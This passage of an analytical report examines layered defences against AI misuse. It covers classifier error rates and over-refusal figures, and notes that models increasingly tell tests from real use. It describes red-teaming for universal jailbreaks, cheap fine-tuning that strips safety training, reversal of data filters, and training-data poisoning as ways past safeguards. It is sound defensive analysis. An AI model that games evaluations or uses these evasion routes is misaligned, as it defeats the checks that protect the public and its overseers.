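where $b$ is the base rate of real attempts, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Even at the middle threshold, about 98% of the people whose requests the classifier blocks have done nothing wrong. Moving from there to the strict threshold stops four more attempts a day and blocks 33,000 more harmless exchanges. That may be a reasonable price if the attempts concern biological weapons, but it is hard to defend for minor fraud.

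The same arithmetic limits human review. If each blocked exchange took five minutes to review, the middle threshold would require more than 50 reviewers working eight-hour days to find 95 real attempts. A provider therefore has to rank its alarms or look for accounts that raise many of them. Automatically suspending customers after one alarm would be worse, because nearly all of those suspended would be innocent.

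### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 system used two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. It held up well through thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat safeguards to find their weaknesses. But it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it awkward to use in a commercial product. Later testing also revealed attacks that worked because each classifier judged only one side of the exchange.

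Cunningham and colleagues responded first with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but used about 50% more compute. They then arranged classifiers in two stages. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, sending suspicious ones to a better classifier rather than blocking them. It can therefore raise many false alarms without disrupting users. In the final version, a probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The decision on those exchanges combines the scores of the probe and the second classifier with almost equal weights. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

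To test each system, the team offered outside testers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other language models graded the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. A jailbreak that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

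| System | Computation, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

About 1,736 hours of red-teaming revealed one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions. In a month-long trial from December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the refusal rate was 0.05%. This includes any requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals cannot be higher.

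The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the rebuilt 2025 design used about as much computation as the original, the final system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal rate improved less than the headline comparison with 0.38% suggests, because the team's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because it rests on very few successful attacks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also differed in the rewards offered and the models protected. Participants in the reward programme for the two-stage system found no universal jailbreak either, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to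 find a universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that a more skilled group would fail.

A successful jailbreak may still give an attacker poor help. One jailbreak reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

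Fable 5 has a wider set of classifiers, which cover offensive cyber security and most of biology and chemistry as well as weapons. Anthropic reported that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing under a reward programme, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The company thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, which requires the logs and account reviews as well as the classifiers.

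### Access tiers

By vetting customers in advance, developers can distinguish a hospital's penetration tester from a criminal when a classifier cannot. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers check applicants' identity, trustworthiness and intended use, and require those they admit to have good security so that criminals cannot reach the model through them.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected network defenders and makers of critical software. Two months later it released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users. It kept this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cyber security and biology. Organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life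 Sciences Verification Program.

When a public user asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit, the classifiers block the request and an older, less capable model answers instead. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the older model is Claude Opus 4.8 for cyber security and Claude Opus 5 for biology. The older model still has its own refusal training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, this fallback leaves the public model performing about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Fable's marginal cyber risk over a model that is already public should therefore be small if the classifiers work, but an attacker who defeats them with a jailbreak has the abilities of Mythos.

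Approval for one field keeps the safeguards for other fields. When Anthropic set up the life sciences programme with the US government for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, participants got safeguards suited to professional research in biology, while all other safeguards remained unchanged. A biologist's stolen account would therefore be less useful to a hacker. Monitoring after approval still has to cover vetted employees who later turn to crime, because they have already passed the identity check and their accounts look legitimate.

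Anthropic also offers a form of access that restricts the task instead of the user. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. They get much of the defensive benefit but have fewer ways to ask for an attack than they would in open conversation.

OpenAI also separates public from trusted access. It gives unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber abilities only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Such schemes make a developer responsible for deciding who counts as a legitimate defender, and the companies it turns down face commercial consequences.

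### Privacy, legitimate research and over-refusal

Logging is the main source of privacy objections. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for companies that buy such services, warned that safety monitoring had moved close to potential government access. Anthropic answered that it would not train new models on the data, would record every time an employee viewed it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It also argued, correctly, that some attacks are visible only across many requests, but this does not establish how long the records need to be kept.

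In September the company offered a different solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Business customers keep the records on cloud systems that they control. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes automated monitoring that runs on those systems. By default, the customer does any human review. This works well for a bank that worries about confidential files and has its own reasons to catch an employee who misuses the model. It is a weaker safeguard if the customer's management is behind the misuse, because the people under suspicion would control the review. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable without any retention until the new system was ready, which temporarily reopened the gap that the 30-day rule had closed.

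Legitimate researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 appeared. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash over rerouting questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security to an older model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. It covered so much of biology because useful and dangerous work overlap. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a harmful virus.

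The verification programmes, the company's longer-term response, help researchers whose institutions can vouch for them, but approval takes effort and few places were available at first. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others, including some abroad. A biologist at a small laboratory in another country was therefore more restricted by the safeguard than one at a large American company, despite being no more dangerous.

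Over-refusal affects people who would never think of applying. In the summer of 2026, a student's question about basic biology could set off Fable's classifiers. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% while continuing to bar virology and toxicology. Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as a fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 then reduced blocks overall by about another 55%, including falls of 60% in cyber security and 40% in biology.

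Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. Readers cannot confirm this from the number of blocks, because a looser threshold would also reduce it. Some of the earlier improvement also came from a change of policy. Since version 5.1, the public model has been allowed to look for software flaws, but still not to write exploits for them. This helps the hospital's penetration tester with half of the job, but it also gives some help to the criminal, who has to find a flaw before exploiting it.

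## How training, deployment, governance and society cover for one another

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recount in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, but the fourth, a low-voltage switch, still worked and prevented the explosion.

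Two layers complement each other when one still works in the cases where the other fails. A second layer that fails in the same cases only repeats the first. The chance that a harmful attempt gets past layers A and B is

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})
$$

where the last term is B's miss rate on the attempts that A has already let through. Suppose a prompt classifier misses 10% of harmful attempts, and the developer adds a second classifier that also misses 10%. If both learned from the same examples and have the same blind spots, the pair still misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 1%. Now suppose the developer adds account review instead, and it catches 19 in 20 of the attempts that the classifier missed. The pair then misses 0.5%, even if account review would have done badly on the attempts that the classifier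 blocks anyway. A developer choosing a new layer therefore needs to know how it performs on the existing layers' failures, which its overall miss rate does not reveal.

### Ways of sorting the layers

Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards into three stages. During training, developers try to make the model safer by curating its data, rewarding good answers and training it to resist known attacks. During deployment, they filter requests and answers, monitor users and limit what an AI agent can affect. After deployment, they and others use watermarks and similar tools to trace models and their output in the wider world. Their *Second Key Update* adds societal resilience as a final layer.

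This scheme shows when each safeguard acts, but not what defeats it. Refusal training and an output classifier belong to different stages, yet one jailbreak may get past both. The tracing tools are also much more useful against some kinds of misuse than others. A watermark can help show that a video is fake, but it doesn't stop someone from following dangerous instructions.

Ee and colleagues, who wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose three other ways of sorting, all adapted from cyber security:

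- **By function.** An organisation lists the jobs it must do, such as governing, measuring and managing risk. This brings in protections that belong to no single stage, including security against insiders, but gives little help in deciding which jobs matter most.
- **By life cycle.** The organisation assigns tasks to each phase from design to operation. This encourages engineers to deal with problems early, but tends to leave out work that spans several phases and anything that outsiders do.
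- **By threat.** Analysts list attackers' methods and find a defence against each. The list can cover attacks on a model and attacks that use a model against someone else, but it leaves out accidents.

They recommended starting with functions, because NIST and others had already written detailed function-based guidance. They also applied the first two methods to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. The commitments left significant gaps in incident response, monitoring after deployment and reviews that tie a release to risk assessment results. Sorting by threat is the most direct way to look for complementary layers, since the analyst starts with a particular failure and checks which defences remain.

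### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, a jailbreak has little to extract. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models for *Deep Ignorance*, some of them on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The models all had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The team used a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

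The filter worked in two steps. Software first searched each document for a list of technical terms, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

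The team also had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of four answers. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version that never showed the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not appear to decline.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore to the filtered models. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after pre-training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not weaken this resistance either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

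Circuit breaking nevertheless covered a gap in the filtering. Filtered models could answer correctly when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, which matters for any model that can search the web. Models with circuit breaking usually could not use the passage. Combining the two methods gave the best protection across the individual attacks, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

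Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases a worry that a model must understand a subject to recognise what to refuse.

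Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added training steps that pushed the model away from medical text. At about one billion parameters, recovering the lost ability took 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone. That was still only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of the tokens in the original training.

Undoing a filter also costs little money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 10,000 steps is a modest amount, and suggested that finding the data would be harder. The fairly harmless dataset and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how much data an attacker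 would need, or how good it would have to be.

Even the resistance to further training may be weaker than it first appeared. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that a small amount of preparation could erase the filtered model's advantage. Their runs were short, but they are enough to show that a model missing some knowledge will not necessarily be slow to recover it. The case for filtering is stronger on a hosted service, where a customer without fine-tuning access cannot retrain the model.

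Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users, including vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted provider could give a filtered model access to sensitive reference material only for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes another method, GRAM, which isolates dual-use abilities during training so that a developer can offer different versions to different users. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the isolation improved with size. Unlike Fable and Mythos, which share one underlying model, these versions would differ in ability, so jailbreaking the public version could not unlock the abilities missing from it.

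### Unlearning and tamper resistance

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability late may not be able to afford to retrain the model on filtered data. It can instead try unlearning, which trains the finished model to suppress the ability. Tamper resistance is how much work it takes to restore an ability, or remove a safeguard, once someone can alter the weights.

Unlearning is convenient but easy to undo. *Second Key Update* cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Glarou and Jaggi found that, at the largest model size, one widely used unlearning method took nearly fourteen times less further training to defeat than their own method. This is likely because unlearning hides knowledge without removing it from the weights. An unlearned model may therefore seem to lack the knowledge when tested but still offer little protection if someone steals it.

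All these figures depend on the attacks the researchers tried. A result of 10,000 steps means that no tested attack succeeded in fewer steps, and a better attack may lower the number.

### Release decisions and the power to halt

A developer can withhold a model if its safeguards are inadequate. This protects against attacks that no one has thought of, because outsiders have no access to the model and so cannot jailbreak it. It does not protect against the developer's own staff or someone who steals the weights.

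Companies assign this power differently. In Bengio and colleagues' comparison, the chipmaker NVIDIA requires a business unit's leader to approve models in its second-highest risk class and an independent committee to approve those in the highest. Naver, a South Korean internet company, rules out deployment when it judges the risk to be high. Magic, an AI start-up, includes halting development among its possible responses when a model crosses a threshold. A committee outside the product team is more likely to resist commercial pressure than a manager whose revenue depends on the launch.

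Any such decision relies on tests, which have become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous ability may therefore go unnoticed before release. Companies can partly make up for this by halting a hosted model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But they can do so only after someone has noticed the problem, and a halt costs the company money for as long as it lasts. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised outside audits of whether companies follow their policies, and cite a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary promises.

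### Barriers in the world

Someone with dangerous instructions still has to carry them out. Bengio and colleagues divide society's defences into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it, or make the next one less damaging. For a biological attack, these could be checks on DNA orders, early detection of an outbreak, stocks of vaccines, and stronger international rules.

Turning information into action can be difficult. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a randomised study in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve 153 novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. These results suggest that barriers at the physical stage still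 matter, although some researchers think such studies overstate the importance of hands-on skill.

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's design. A careful supplier checks who the customer is and compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. These checks can stop an order whether the customer used a hosted AI model, a stolen one or a textbook.

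The main weakness of DNA screening is that most of it checks only for similarity to known hazards. AI tools can design proteins that keep a function but have unfamiliar sequences. Chan and colleagues report that existing screening did not reliably detect such designs when researchers tested it. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised software detected substantially more. Suppliers also see only their own orders, and a laboratory with a benchtop machine can make DNA without an outside supplier. Chan and colleagues recommend checking what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, sharing information between suppliers and building screening into the machines. Systems such as SecureDNA can compare an order with a controlled database without revealing the contents of either.

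A software patch closes a flaw to every attacker, including one with a stolen AI model, but it protects only those who install it. AI can help defenders find flaws early. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in 2025. Attackers can use the same kind of tool, so defenders need to act quickly. Where patching is slow, dividing a network into sections can stop an intrusion from spreading, and offline backups can restore data.

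### Which layers survive each failure

The table applies the threat-based method to five failures. The last column shows why the remaining layers may still be insufficient.

| Failure | Layers that no longer work | Layers that still stand | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Account checks, classifiers, logs, suspension, power to halt | Data filtering; DNA screening; software patching | The thief can retrain the model |
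| Jailbreak | Refusals and any classifier that the jailbreak also defeats | Data filtering; account review; suspension; barriers in the world | Review may come after the answer |
| False identity | Account checks and vetted access | Safeguards that approval does not lift; account review; screening of DNA sequences | The same false identity may satisfy a DNA supplier |
| Novel threat | Data filters, classifiers and tests aimed at known dangers | Logs and human review; power to halt; outbreak detection; backups | Someone must first recognise the danger |
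| Insider | Access controls that the insider runs or can bypass | Approval by several people; logs that the insider cannot alter; data filtering; barriers in the world | A laboratory insider may bypass physical controls too |

A developer worried mainly about theft gains little from a third classifier and more from data filtering or better computer security. Layers that depend on a list of known dangers fail against a novel threat, so general measures such as outbreak detection become more useful, even though they are too slow to stop the first request.

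Societal barriers help in every row of the table. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-related harms, so developers have no sound basis for relaxing their own safeguards on the assumption that society will cope.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) matches threats with defences in hardware, software, institutions and legal liability, and also concludes that no single layer covers every threat. Liability gives a company a reason to maintain its safeguards, but has little effect on an attacker who expects to escape the courts.

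### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses much the same layers of protection as one whose weights are stolen. The remaining layers are the limits of the model's knowledge, the developer's decision about whether to release the weights, the rules of hosting platforms and real-world barriers to misuse.

Releasing a model's weights therefore requires stronger evidence of safety than hosting it. Testing the original version is not enough, because an attacker can modify it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests. However, it reflects only the methods and data available at the time, and people can keep using and improving downloaded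 copies for years.

The main reason to restrict open-weight releases is that nobody can undo them. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. *Second Key Update* reports that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make people less safe if they have no supervised alternative. On this view, people who lose access to open models turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved software, where oversight is weaker. By December 2025, American authorities had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of cyber security leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used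 prohibited AI tools.

Restriction also affects countries unequally. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these have specialised AI chips. Elsewhere, an open-weight model may be the only way to run a capable system without sending sensitive data abroad. Open release also lets more outside researchers find flaws. Closed models can still be tampered with. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents.

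These are serious drawbacks, but the evidence that restriction increases misuse is indirect. Chip smuggling and office workers' use of banned chatbots do not show what happens when a developer keeps one dangerous model private. The fine-tuning comparison also leaves out the fact that a host can inspect customers' training data and close the service, which the publisher of a downloadable model cannot do.

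The argument about displacement is strongest when people can already download a comparable model, because withholding another then burdens honest users and does little to hinder attackers. The argument is weakest for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, because attackers have no equivalent to turn to. Restricting that model can also provide months of preparation when they are most valuable, letting software companies patch flaws and DNA suppliers improve their screening.

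Gomes proposes moving some controls into hardware, for example through chips that can verify which workloads they run. This could make large-scale retraining easier to detect. It would do less about small models on ordinary computers, whose rapid spread Gomes also documents, or about the many chips already in use that lack these features.

### Specialised biological models

Developers cannot use refusal training on a biological model trained on protein or genome sequences, even when the model runs on a hosted service. The user typically enters part of a sequence and gets back a prediction or a new design. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may enter the same sequence, and the model has no information about either person's purpose, so it cannot refuse in the way a chatbot can.

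Developers have mostly relied on data filtering instead. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues tested the approach by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered versions gained only 36% as much ability on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones, but 99% as much on other proteins.

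Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the average effect, while the influenza family showed almost none. With the missing sequences available, it cost only about $47 to $79 in computing to undo the protection and restore the largest model's ability to predict viral proteins. Biological sequence databases are often public, so an attacker may find the necessary data more easily than someone trying to retrain a filtered chatbot.

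Chan and colleagues therefore consider access control the most important layer for these models, but it is often absent. They cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the leading tools the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The surveyors found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how tightly its developers controlled access, which suggests that many teams release their tools openly out of habit rather than after assessing the risk.

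Without access control, DNA screening has to provide much of the protection. But protein-design models can produce unfamiliar sequences with known functions, which similarity-based screening tends to miss. Screening by function would be a better safeguard for these models, because a redesigned protein has to keep its harmful function to be useful to an attacker.

An AI agent can restore some of the missing judgement. If a language model operates the biological tool for a user, it can consider the request and refuse before any design begins. But the agent may also make the tool easier for a novice to use. Chan and colleagues recommend giving such agents only the permissions they need, logging their actions and requiring a person to authorise any potentially dangerous step. These controls work only if users have to go through the agent, and someone who has downloaded the biological model can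 run it directly.

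## Whether the layers fail independently

Every safeguard that developers have is flawed, which is the main reason for using several. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Swiss cheese diagram and argue that layering flawed techniques can give much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on two premises:

1. Each layer stops some share of harmful attempts.
2. The layers fail independently, so an attempt that has got past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

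If both are true, the combined miss rate is the product of the separate ones:

$$
m = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n
$$

If three layers each miss 10% of attempts and fail independently, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Analysts use the same multiplication in layer of protection analysis, but only after checking that the layers share no essential parts.

The first premise is mostly sound, although a layer's miss rate depends on which attempts it is tested against. A classifier that misses 10% of the jailbreaks in a test may miss far more of a newer kind. If a developer measures refusal training on crude requests and a classifier on expert jailbreaks, the product of the two miss rates is not the success rate of any real attacker. The second premise is much harder to defend, and small departures from it greatly change the result.

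### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to correct the product for shared causes. The beta-factor model splits a component's failures into those with a cause of their own and those whose cause disables the whole group. The Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction. The NRC's handbook for risk analysts writes a component's total failure probability $Q$ as

$$
Q = (1-\beta)Q + \beta Q
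$$

If $n$ layers have the same miss rate, an attempt gets through when the shared cause is present or when every layer fails for its own reasons. The combined miss rate is then approximately

$$
m \approx \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^n + \beta Q
$$

If three layers each miss 10% of misuse attempts, and a tenth of those misses come from a cause shared by all three, about 1.07% of attempts (0.09³ + 0.01) get past every layer. That is more than ten times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers failed independently.

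| Number of layers, each missing 10% | Independent | β = 10% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 3.49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 3.00% |

Adding similar layers reduces only the first term of the formula, so the miss rate cannot fall below the second term, βQ. For a developer with three layers and a β of 10%, adding a fourth would barely lower the miss rate, but halving β would cut it from 1.07% to 0.59%.

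The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every layer. The NRC's own plant models use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which separates failures of exactly two components from failures of three. Suppose that 90% of each layer's misses are its own, 8% are shared with one other layer and 2% with both. The NRC's formula for three components, any one of which is enough, gives

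$$
0.09^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}(0.09 \times 0.008) + 0.002 \approx 0.0038
$$

or 0.38%. The beta-factor model would have overstated the miss rate almost threefold, and the product rule would have understated it almost fourfold.

The NRC can estimate such fractions because it has records of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021. AI developers have no comparable records. Bengio and colleagues report that models and attacks change too fast for researchers to test safeguards easily under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work. The β of 10% used here is therefore illustrative, and the true value for a given set of AI safeguards could be much higher or lower.

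### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately to do the same job would fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems, such as the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which compared the output of two programs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with many versions again.

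*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why redundancy is less secure for software than for machinery. Physical parts wear out, often independently. Software has design faults that are present from the start, and the benefit of extra versions depends on whether those faults show up on different occasions. AI classifiers resemble software in this respect, since they do not wear out.

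*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption statistically. Nancy Leveson is the safety engineer who later criticised the Swiss cheese model. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before joining the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

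Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of the million tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Programs from one university also failed together with programs from the other, so a shared teacher or classroom did not explain the joint failures.

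About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases, so it would have been no use as a backup for the second program's mistake.

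Proponents of N-version programming objected, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and some of his former students. They argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that none of those experiments had tested for independence. The most recent had counted identical faults, but a vote fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if their faults differ.

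The reply gives one side of a bitter dispute, but later evidence supports it. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs written with a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently. The critics may still have been right that better methods reduce shared faults, but nobody had measured that effect, and it would lower β, though not to zero.

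Redundancy nevertheless helped. A single program in the original experiment failed on average 700 times in a million, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed only once or twice in a million. The exact ratio does not apply to AI safeguards, because a group of three programs that vote fails when two are wrong, while a set of three layers fails only when all three miss.

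### Difficult cases without a shared part

Knight and Leveson found that faults in unrelated parts of different programs could also coincide, because the same inputs exposed them. Some cases are hard for everyone, and this alone can invalidate the product rule even when the layers share no parts or authors.

Suppose that 90% of harmful attempts are clumsy and each layer misses 2% of those, while the other 10% are skilful and each layer misses 82%. A layer's overall miss rate is still 10%. If the layers' failures are independent within each group, three of them let through

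$$
0.9 \times 0.02^3 + 0.1 \times 0.82^3 \approx 0.055
$$

or 5.5%, which is 55 times what the product rule predicts. Nearly everything that gets through is skilful. If attackers then stop sending clumsy requests, the combined miss rate rises to 55%, with no change in any layer.

An ordinary test of a few hundred trials per layer shows roughly how often each layer fails, but not whether the layers fail independently. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the arguments for taking it for granted are too weak.

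### What AI safeguards have in common

A prompt classifier, a model's refusals and an answer classifier often come from one company and one project, even though a diagram shows them as separate. Nuclear analysts look for shared service conditions, environment, design and maintenance, which can make several safeguards fail together. A similar search through a developer's safeguards finds several likely shared causes of failure.

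A classifier may be built from the same base model as the system it protects, or from a smaller model in the same family. If that base model handles a rare language poorly, the system may fail to refuse a harmful request in that language and the classifier may fail to flag it. Linear probes depend even more closely on the main model because they read its internal activations. If those activations don't represent a request as dangerous, a probe may have little to detect. Layers connected in this way can still be partly independent, as the probe and the second classifier were in Anthropic's 2026 system.

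Layers can also fail together because they share training examples. If a danger is missing from the constitution that Anthropic uses to generate examples, it will be missing from the training of every classifier built from that constitution, whether the classifier reads prompts or answers. An attacker might also create a shared fault deliberately. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data caused undesired outputs in response to specific prompts. If a developer trained a model and its classifier on the same contaminated data, the attack could affect both.

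A developer's threat model describes who might misuse a model and how, and it influences nearly all of the developer's safeguards. A company that expects novices to ask about known pathogens will write its refusal examples, classifier rules and account alerts with those users in mind. An expert with an unfamiliar plan could get past all of these safeguards because they rely on the same assumption, just as one underestimate of the tsunami's height left many of Fukushima's generators exposed.

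Such an error is harder to find when the same team builds and tests the layers. Knight and Leveson point out that mistakes common among programmers are probably also common among the people who write test cases. They cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Outside testers help only if they bring their own idea of the threat. If the developer gives them eight questions to work from, for example, even talented testers will be limited in what they discover.

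Commercial pressure can affect every layer at once, through decisions that a technical diagram of the safeguards would not show. Suppose customers complain about refusals and a company loosens all three layers, so that each misses 20% of attempts instead of 10%. Even if the layers fail independently, the combined miss rate rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. A rushed launch could similarly shorten the testing of every layer.

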